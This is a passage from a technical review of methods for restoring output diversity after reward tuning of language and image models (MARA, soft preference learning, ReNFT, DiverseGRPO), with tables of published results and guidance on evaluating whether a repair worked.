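Some of the lost reward was presumably for gloss, so losing it may be an improvement. But the corrected model was also close to FLUX on most other quality measures, so the vector may simply have weakened the tuning. Stopping ordinary DanceGRPO when its reward reached 0.319 and measuring the variety of its images would distinguish between the two explanations. The correction seems to do more than weaken the tuning, though, since styles and layouts became more varied than in FLUX itself.

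Learning the vector took 3,000 steps, though each step updates only that vector. The method needs access to the internals of a reward model that compares text and image embeddings. One vector can correct only a bias that is similar for all prompts.

### Making all good answers equally likely

In KL-penalised training, the optimal probability of each output is given by a formula that depends on its reward and its base probability. GX-Chen and colleagues use this formula to adjust the reward so that all sufficiently good outputs have the same probability. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA).

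The developer sets a quality threshold τ. In each batch, MARA takes as its anchor z the output that the base model finds most probable among those that reach the threshold. With p for base probability, as before, the new reward is

R̄(y) = R(y), if R(y) < τ,

R̄(y) = R(z) + β[log p(z) − log p(y)], if R(y) ≥ τ.

Substituting the second line into the formula for the optimum cancels p(y):

p(y) exp(R̄(y)/β) = p(z) exp(R(z)/β).

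The right-hand side is the same for every good output, so they are all equally likely at the optimum. Outputs below the threshold keep their original reward.

In the earlier example, the common mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log base probability of −4.05, and the rare mode has a reward of 1.0 and a log base probability of −5.95. If each mode is treated as a single output, ordinary training at β = 0.1 favours the rare one by 65 to 35. With a threshold of 0.7, the common one becomes the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.75. The rare one gets 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.90, or 0.94, which makes the two equally probable. The same formula balances them at any other β, which no fixed pair of rewards could do.

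MARA also counteracts feedback during training. With q for the tuned model's probability, each good output's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by

R(z) − β log[q(y)/p(z)].

This factor falls as an output becomes more common, so a good answer that gets ahead by chance loses some of its incentive.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on the task of answering 1 or 2 at random, where nearly all the ordinary runs had collapsed. Many MARA runs gave the two numbers nearly equal probability while still learning the required format. This worked with either direction of the KL penalty. The changes to the reward can be very small. If the base model answers 1 four times as often as 2, MARA raises the reward for answering 2 from 1 to 1.014 at β = 0.01.

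The chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B was harder. GX-Chen and colleagues evaluated the model on a separate set of prompts that allow varied answers. MARA's threshold can be a high percentile of the rewards in each batch when no natural cutoff exists. RLOO, the method that MARA modifies here, compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group:

| Model | Training reward | Reward from a different model | Distinct kinds of answer | Embedding diversity |
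|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 with GRPO to 4.62 with the forward penalty, but only to 4.14 with the reverse penalty, which is the theory's main subject. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the larger gain is only suggestive and the smaller one could easily be chance. Embedding diversity did not improve, so the model may have given more kinds of answer that were, on average, no further apart in meaning.

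MARA's formula may also have contributed, because it makes individual outputs equally likely, whereas users care about modes. If one story idea has 10,000 acceptable wordings and another has 100, equal probability for every wording gives the first idea about 99 per cent of the stories.

Results from drug discovery fit this explanation. GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to models that write molecules as text, rewarding molecules that bind to a target and can be made. On two tasks, the number of different high-scoring molecules rose by about 4 per cent, from 6,569 to 6,834 and from 5,433 to 5,635. The number of kinds of molecule, a coarser count based on substructures, fell from 67 to 59 on the first task, with standard deviations of 3 and 8 across five runs, and barely changed on the second, going from 35 to 36.

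The method adds almost no computation, because the KL penalty already requires the base model's probabilities. It is risky for long outputs, however. If two good answers of 200 tokens differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 100. The less probable answer then gains 0.1 in reward at β = 0.001 but 10 at β = 0.1, which is more than twice the reward gained from tuning in the chat experiment. Strange text that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold would get the largest bonus.

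### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

MARA removes the influence of the base model only among good outputs. Soft preference learning, which Slocum and colleagues proposed alongside their analysis of majority amplification, reduces it everywhere by splitting the KL penalty. The penalty is the difference between two quantities:

KL(q ‖ p) = H(q, p) − H(q).

The entropy H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y) measures how widely the tuned model spreads its probability. The cross-entropy H(q, p) = −Σ q(y) log p(y) is large when the tuned model produces outputs that the base model finds improbable. Ordinary training gives both the weight β, so a developer who wants more entropy also has to accept a stronger pull towards the base model. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, λ:

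J = average reward + λ H(q) − β H(q, p).

The optimum is then

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^(β/λ) exp(R(y)/λ).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same result for a KL penalty combined with an entropy bonus. The entropy weight λ sets how strongly reward gaps count, and the ratio β/λ sets how much the base model's preferences matter. When λ = β, the combined objective is the ordinary one.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer a to answer b, and the base model gives a four times as often. In a standard reward model, the reward gap is log 1.5. The two weights then give these odds in favour of a:

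| Weights | Odds of a to b | Share of a |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, λ = β = 0.1 | 231 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Ordinary penalty, λ = β = 1 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Separate weights, λ = 1, β = 0.1 | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |

Separate weights bring the output close to the raters' 60 per cent, but they also weaken the base model's protection against nonsense. Suppose raters prefer a good answer to a bad one by 19 to 1, and the base model finds the bad one a thousand times less likely. An ordinary penalty with β = 1 makes the good answer 19,000 times as likely as the bad one. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, it is only 38 times as likely. A language model can write far more than 38 different bad answers, so together they can be more likely than the good one.

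The method needs no encoder and no extra samples. It can replace the loss in DPO, where the reward gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one becomes

λ log[q(preferred)/q(rejected)] − β log[p(preferred)/p(rejected)].

At the optimum, this is equivalent to training with an ordinary penalty and then applying a temperature of λ/β to whole answers. Ordinary software applies temperature to one token at a time, which has a different effect. Slocum and colleagues report that the method balances quality and diversity better than raising the sampling temperature does, and that it improves accuracy on hard problems when the model has several attempts.

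### Why entropy bonuses fail for flow generators

An entropy term is much less useful in a flow generator trained with Flow-GRPO. At each denoising step, the network predicts an average next state, and the software adds random noise whose size σ√Δt comes from a fixed schedule. For a picture represented by d numbers, the entropy of that step is

(d/2) log(2πe σ²Δt).

The network's weights do not appear in this formula, so training can change where each step leads but not how random it is. Policy entropy, the randomness of the model's choices, therefore stays nearly constant while the pictures become more alike.

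A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first step draws a random number with a standard deviation of 1, and the second step multiplies it by c and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At c = 1, the final states have a standard deviation of about 1. If training reduces c to 0, their standard deviation falls to 0.1. The second step adds the same noise in both cases, so its entropy does not change, even though the final states have lost nearly all their variety.

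A developer who monitors policy entropy would therefore miss the collapse, and an entropy bonus would give the network nothing to improve. Perceptual entropy instead measures how widely the pictures spread in a vision encoder's feature space. The logarithm of the Vendi score is one such entropy. It falls when the pictures become alike, so training can reward it or keep it above a minimum.

DRIFT's diversity reward is closely related, because it also measures spread in an encoder's feature space. Its results suggest that this kind of signal can slow collapse. They also suggest the same precautions, since an encoder counts broken pictures as varied and misses differences it was not trained to detect. The reward requires an encoder pass for every picture in the group, and the groups must be large enough to give a useful estimate of spread.

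### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what they need and in whether they can reach outputs that the model has stopped producing:

| Method | Needs a separate encoder | Reaches outputs missing from the samples | Extra link to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivPO | No, unless another model judges variety | No | None |
| DRIFT's selection and diversity reward | Yes | No | None |
| DiverseGRPO's bonus | Yes | No | None |
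| DiverseGRPO's early-step penalty | No | Possibly, by pulling compositions back | The generator stays near the base model early on |
| D²-Align | No, it uses the reward model's own | Possibly, by following the reward's gradient | The correction comes from untuned pictures |
| MARA | No | No | Base probabilities enter the reward |
| Soft preference learning | No | Only if the training pairs include them | A separately weighted pull |
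| Perceptual entropy | Yes | Not when used as a reward on samples | None |

Reweighting, even with a bonus for rarity, can reward only pictures that appear among the samples, so it usually misses rare modes. A mode that makes up 0.1 per cent of the output has a 1.6 per cent chance of appearing among 16 samples and a 9.5 per cent chance among 100. These methods therefore belong at the start of a run, while the model is still varied. A team that has only a collapsed checkpoint needs another source of alternatives, such as the base-model steps in ReNFT.

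For language models, DivPO is a sensible first choice when the reward is a learned score and there is enough compute to sample several responses per prompt, because it favours rare responses only among those that meet a quality threshold. MARA suits short answers with a clear test of correctness, where the threshold is obvious and the log-probabilities are small in magnitude. Soft preference learning is better when raters disagree and the outputs should reflect the split in their preferences.

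If an image generator produces similar pictures from the same prompt, DRIFT or DiverseGRPO targets this directly. If it gives different prompts the same look, a diversity bonus within each prompt's group may not remove that look, and correcting or replacing the reward model is the better starting point. DRIFT and DiverseGRPO both train on DreamSim distances, so the evaluation should use a different encoder and some human judges.

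## Judging whether a repair succeeded

A successful repair gives users more good alternatives and keeps most of the quality that tuning added. A greater average distance between outputs does not establish this, because noise and mistakes also increase distance. A developer can apply this acceptance test in order:

1. Set a target for each kind of task, including tasks on which the answer should not vary.
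2. Measure reward and variety on held-out prompts for the base, collapsed and repaired models.
3. Score the same outputs with a reward model that played no part in tuning or repair.
4. Have people look at whole sets of outputs without knowing which model made them.
5. If the model will go through more tuning, check that the added variety survives it.

### Setting a target for each task

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, divide requests into eight categories according to which differences between answers matter to a user. The first two columns below follow their scheme, and the third suggests a target for each category:

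| Example request | What should vary | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing | The same correct answer every time |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country | The answer, among correct ones | Most correct answers appear over many samples |
| Roll a make-believe six-sided die | The number | Each number one time in six |
| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method | Several methods, one result |
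| Design a comfortable, low-energy room | The approach | Several workable designs |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective | Different emphases, no false claims |
| Tell me a riddle | Creative elements | As varied as people's riddles |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Views and suggestions | Suggestions for different kinds of people |

A repair tested only on prompts about riddles and gifts could harm answers to questions with one correct answer, and the tests would miss it. When Jain and colleagues used general prompts for variety, such as a request for a different answer, five attempts at a question with one correct answer produced about two different answers on average. When the prompts specified what could vary, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to one answer. These prompts also produced two or three methods for mathematics problems, which the general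 prompts did not.

The choice of metric matters too. Eleven people judged whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Embedding distance had a correlation of 0.78 with their majority verdicts overall, but only 0.43 on questions with a single answer. Language-model judges that were told what should vary had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The figures for individual categories are rough because each category had only 15 pairs.

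Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between quality and variety when they measured quality with a reward model and variety by vocabulary. The trade-off almost disappeared for GPT-4o when they instead measured quality with a checklist written for each prompt and variety by counting meaningfully different answers. The reward model may have underrated unusual answers, or the checklist's five-point scale may have been too coarse to show small losses in quality. A fall in reward after repair is therefore a reason to look at the outputs, but it does not prove that quality fell.

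For pictures, the developer can set the target separately for each attribute. A prompt for three red apples on a table fixes the number and colour of the apples but leaves the table, lighting and angle free. For the free attributes, a reasonable reference is the variety among the base model's pictures that satisfy the prompt.

### Whether narrowing is mostly quality control

If tuning mainly removed bad outputs, there is little to restore. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) make this case in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* by comparing the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. They drew five answers to each of 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But average length also rose, from 37 to 412 words, and GPT-4's helpfulness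 rating rose from 2.21 to 4.78 out of 5.

GPT-4 also judged how much of each base answer the chat model's answer covered. Base answers with new content tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly repeated points already in the chat answer. On controversial questions, the base model usually argued yes or no, whereas the chat model more often presented both sides and did so consistently. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several. Someone who reads only one answer may therefore learn more about the disagreement from the chat model than from the base model.

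Length may explain part of the increase in overlap, because long answers about the same topic share many words even when they argue different things. GPT-4 classified the missing points as helpful or unhelpful, so if it undervalues unusual answers, their loss would look harmless.

The argument also applies only when a single answer can contain several alternatives. A long reply can present both sides of a debate, but a story cannot include the other stories the model might have told, and a picture has only one composition. When Karouzos and colleagues tested story writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 in the base model to about 2.6 in the finished Olmo models. An automatic judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. Some of the lost stories were surely bad, but a higher average rating does not show that all of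 them were.

On contested values, the Instruct model's answers agreed more than they contradicted each other, so its positions may have narrowed as well as its wording. The agreement could be harmless if every answer presents the main views. A developer can check by reading the long answers to see whether they cover those views, then asking the model for one-sentence answers and for arguments on each side.

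Concentration can also make errors worse. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model Karouzos and colleagues tested. They conclude that quality control and real narrowing both reduce variety, in proportions that depend on the task. The target should therefore be almost no variety for factual answers and much more for stories. Averaging over all tasks would hide this difference.

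### ReNFT's results measured from the base model

Bao and colleagues used held-out prompts, as the second step requires. On PickScore, they report that ReNFT retained 98.9 per cent of the collapsed model's reward (23.26 compared with 23.51) and increased DreamSim distance by 58.8 per cent, from 0.119 to 0.189. The retention percentage makes the loss of reward look small because the base model already scores 21.73. A repair that undid all the tuning would still retain 92.4 per cent.

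The underlying problem is that PickScore, like other reward models, has no meaningful zero, because only differences between scores matter. Subtracting 20 from every score would leave its predicted preferences unchanged but lower ReNFT's reward retention from 98.9 to 92.9 per cent. Measuring from the base model avoids this:

share of reward gain kept = (repaired − base) / (collapsed − base),

share of lost diversity recovered = (repaired − collapsed) / (base − collapsed).

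The first formula uses rewards and the second uses distances. For PickScore, the repair kept 1.53 of the 1.78 points gained (86 per cent) and recovered 0.070 of the 0.123 lost in DreamSim distance (57 per cent). For GenEval, it kept 97 per cent of the gain and recovered 43 per cent of the lost distance.

The table applies the same calculation to the other published results. It includes DiverseGRPO and E²PO (which perturbs the prompt's embedding), two methods designed to prevent collapse during tuning. Their diversity figures measure how much of the loss under ordinary DiffusionNFT training they avoided. The E²PO results come from Bao and colleagues' own reproduction. Bao and colleagues also measured distance using embeddings from DINOv3, another vision network.

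| Method, generator and reward | Reward retention | Reward gain kept | DreamSim recovered | LPIPS recovered | DINOv3 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNFT, SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 98.9% | 86% | 57% | 80% | 50% |
| ReNFT, SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 99.0% | 97% | 43% | 52% | 56% |
| ReNFT, FLUX.2 klein 4B, PickScore | 98.9% | 88% | 35% | 52% | 23% |
| ReNFT, FLUX.2 klein 9B, PickScore | 98.7% | 76% | 44% | 67% | 37% |
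| DiverseGRPO, SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 97.8% | 71% | 36% | 45% | 24% |
| DiverseGRPO, SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 91.9% | 74% | 26% | 41% | 31% |
| E²PO, SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 98.6% | 81% | 38% | 40% | 34% |
| E²PO, SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 97.4% | 91% | 29% | 43% | 37% |

ReNFT still does better than both alternatives on every measure, but the repair looks less complete than it does from the headline figures alone. The larger FLUX.2 model loses almost a quarter of the reward gained, despite 98.7 per cent retention. The estimate of recovered diversity also depends heavily on the encoder, ranging from 23 to 52 per cent for the smaller FLUX.2 model.

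In the Stable Diffusion comparisons, the collapsed model is ReNFT's starting checkpoint after 50 more steps of ordinary training, so the figures compare two ways of using those steps. The comparisons use a single random seed and measure diversity on only 100 prompts, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

### Different guidance strengths

Bao and colleagues sampled the base model and the GRPO-type models, including DiverseGRPO, at a guidance strength of 4.5. They sampled the DiffusionNFT, E²PO and ReNFT models at 1, which in this convention means no guidance. For FLUX.2, they used a strength of 4 for the base models and no guidance for the tuned ones. The recalculated shares therefore reflect both training and guidance.

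Stronger guidance reduces variety by itself. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that when guidance on Stable Diffusion 1.4 increased from 3.5 to 7.5, the Vendi score fell, and so did recall, the share of the real pictures' range that a model covers. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, tested a range of guidance strengths on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that recall was highest at a strength of 1.

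The two predictions that guidance combines may contain errors that are similar for similar noisy pictures. Guidance would then magnify these errors and push neighbouring pictures towards the same result. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strong guidance early in sampling reduces overall diversity, while strong guidance late in sampling reduces differences in fine detail.

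Guidance also raises the base model's reward. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, it increased Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's PickScore from 20.51 to 22.34 and its GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.63. If removing guidance lowered PickScore by the same 1.83 points on Bao and colleagues' prompts, the base model would score 19.90 without it, and ReNFT would have kept 93 per cent of the gain instead of 86 per cent.

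The share of diversity recovered would probably be lower if it were measured against the unguided base model. Bao and colleagues do not report that model's DreamSim distance, but replacing the current baseline of 0.242 with 0.30, for example, would lower the recovery from 57 to 39 per cent.

The published comparison is defensible because people normally use the base model with guidance, and Zheng and colleagues argue that reward training can replace guidance. It therefore measures the difference a user would notice when switching models, but it does not isolate the effect of training. ReNFT's 58.8 per cent increase over DiffusionNFT and its lead over E²PO do not have this problem, because all three models ran without guidance. Part of ReNFT's lead over DiverseGRPO may come from the difference in guidance.

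Comparing DiverseGRPO with Flow-GRPO is a fairer test, because Bao and colleagues sampled both at the same setting, 4.5. On PickScore, DiverseGRPO lost 34 per cent less DreamSim distance than Flow-GRPO and scored slightly higher on reward. On GenEval, it lost 13 per cent less and scored clearly higher.

Running every model at a guidance scale of 4.5 would not solve the problem, because guidance can lower a tuned model's reward. In *GuidanceNFT*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding guidance to a DiffusionNFT model tuned on GenEval reduced its reward from 0.900 to 0.657. The evaluator should instead sample the base model both with and without guidance and report both results. Many of the base model's unguided pictures will not match the prompt, so the evaluator should also measure variety among only those that do.

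### Other reward models and human judgement

The reward used in training cannot detect failures it does not measure. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DiffusionNFT to draw legible text. The model scored 0.971 on the text reward but only 0.035 on GenEval, where the unguided base model scored 0.283. It could write the requested words while leaving out the scene around them.

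For the PickScore repair, Bao and colleagues also report three scores that training did not use. ReNFT kept 92 per cent of the gain over the base model on ImageReward, 88 per cent on HPS-v2.1 and 56 per cent on an aesthetic score. For both FLUX.2 models, ImageReward was slightly higher after repair than before. The aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt, so the repair may have removed some general polish while keeping most of the improvement in following prompts.

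These scores are not fully independent, because preference models can share biases, such as a bias toward glossy pictures. The results for the GenEval repair include no outside quality score, so the 97 per cent figure shows only that the requested objects were still correct.

People have to judge sets of pictures, because a single picture cannot show variety. In a blind study by Backour and colleagues, 41 people cast 1,458 votes, each between two single pictures. They preferred a guidance strength of 4.14 to one of 1.6, and the difference in ratings corresponds to the stronger setting winning about 73 per cent of comparisons. The weaker setting had a better Fréchet inception distance, which takes variety into account, but the voters could not judge variety from single pictures.

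A test of a repair could show raters 12 pictures from each model for the same prompt, in random order and without labels. Raters should judge quality, match to the prompt and variety separately. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, asked 15 volunteers about all three in 20 comparisons. Bao and colleagues show grids of samples, which readers can inspect themselves, but these do not replace blind ratings.

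### How a repair can pass a distance test without working

Adding noise is the simplest way to increase the distance between pictures. The sampling method CADS makes pictures more varied by perturbing the signal the generator receives from the prompt, but Bhat and colleagues note that the pictures often follow the prompt less closely as a result. Evaluators can detect this with CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

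Prompt-matching scores such as CLIPScore can miss visual damage. Shielded Diffusion, which pushes samples apart during generation, increased DreamSim distance from 0.27 to 0.40 and barely changed CLIPScore, from 32.43 to 32.11. But Bhat and colleagues show artefacts in its pictures that a person would notice immediately.

A model can also become more varied than the base model without recovering the base model's full range. In the DRIFT experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Liu and colleagues found that CADS raised DreamSim distance from 0.751 to 0.777 but covered only 65 per cent of that range. A distance above the base model's is therefore a warning sign of over-dispersion.

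Unsafe answers can raise a diversity score too. Suppose a collapsed chatbot refuses a harmful request in the same words 16 times, so the average distance between replies is 0. After repair, it refuses 12 times in those same words and gives four different harmful answers. If each harmful answer has a distance of 1 from every other reply, the average rises to 0.45. Testing only one reply per request could miss the harmful answers. A model that complies with a harmful request 2 per cent of the time has a 28 per cent chance of complying at least once in 16 attempts.

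| What increased the distance | Check that catches it |
|---|---|
| Noise or visual damage | People inspect sets of full-size pictures |
| Outputs that ignore the prompt | A prompt-matching score and a separate reward model |
| Wrong answers | Accuracy on single-answer questions, and variety among correct outputs |
| Variety unlike the base model's | Coverage of the base model's acceptable outputs |
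| Unsafe answers | The rate of unsafe replies over many samples per harmful request |

### Whether the gain survives further training

A repaired model may collapse again if developers continue to tune it. To test this, they can run the planned training from both the repaired and the collapsed checkpoints, with the same prompts and number of steps, and measure variety every few steps. If the two models end up with equally little variety, the repair has only delayed the collapse.

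Bao and colleagues did not run this test, but diversity in their PickScore repair began to fall before the repair ended, even though ReNFT guards against this by favouring pictures made with base-model steps. Diversity might fall faster under ordinary reward training, which has no such guard. Similarly, in the Olmo models, broader training examples restored variety among correct algebra solutions, but DPO then removed much of it.

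The simplest precaution is to make repair the last training stage. If more preference tuning has to follow, the developer should use an objective that protects diversity and repeat the acceptance test on the final model.
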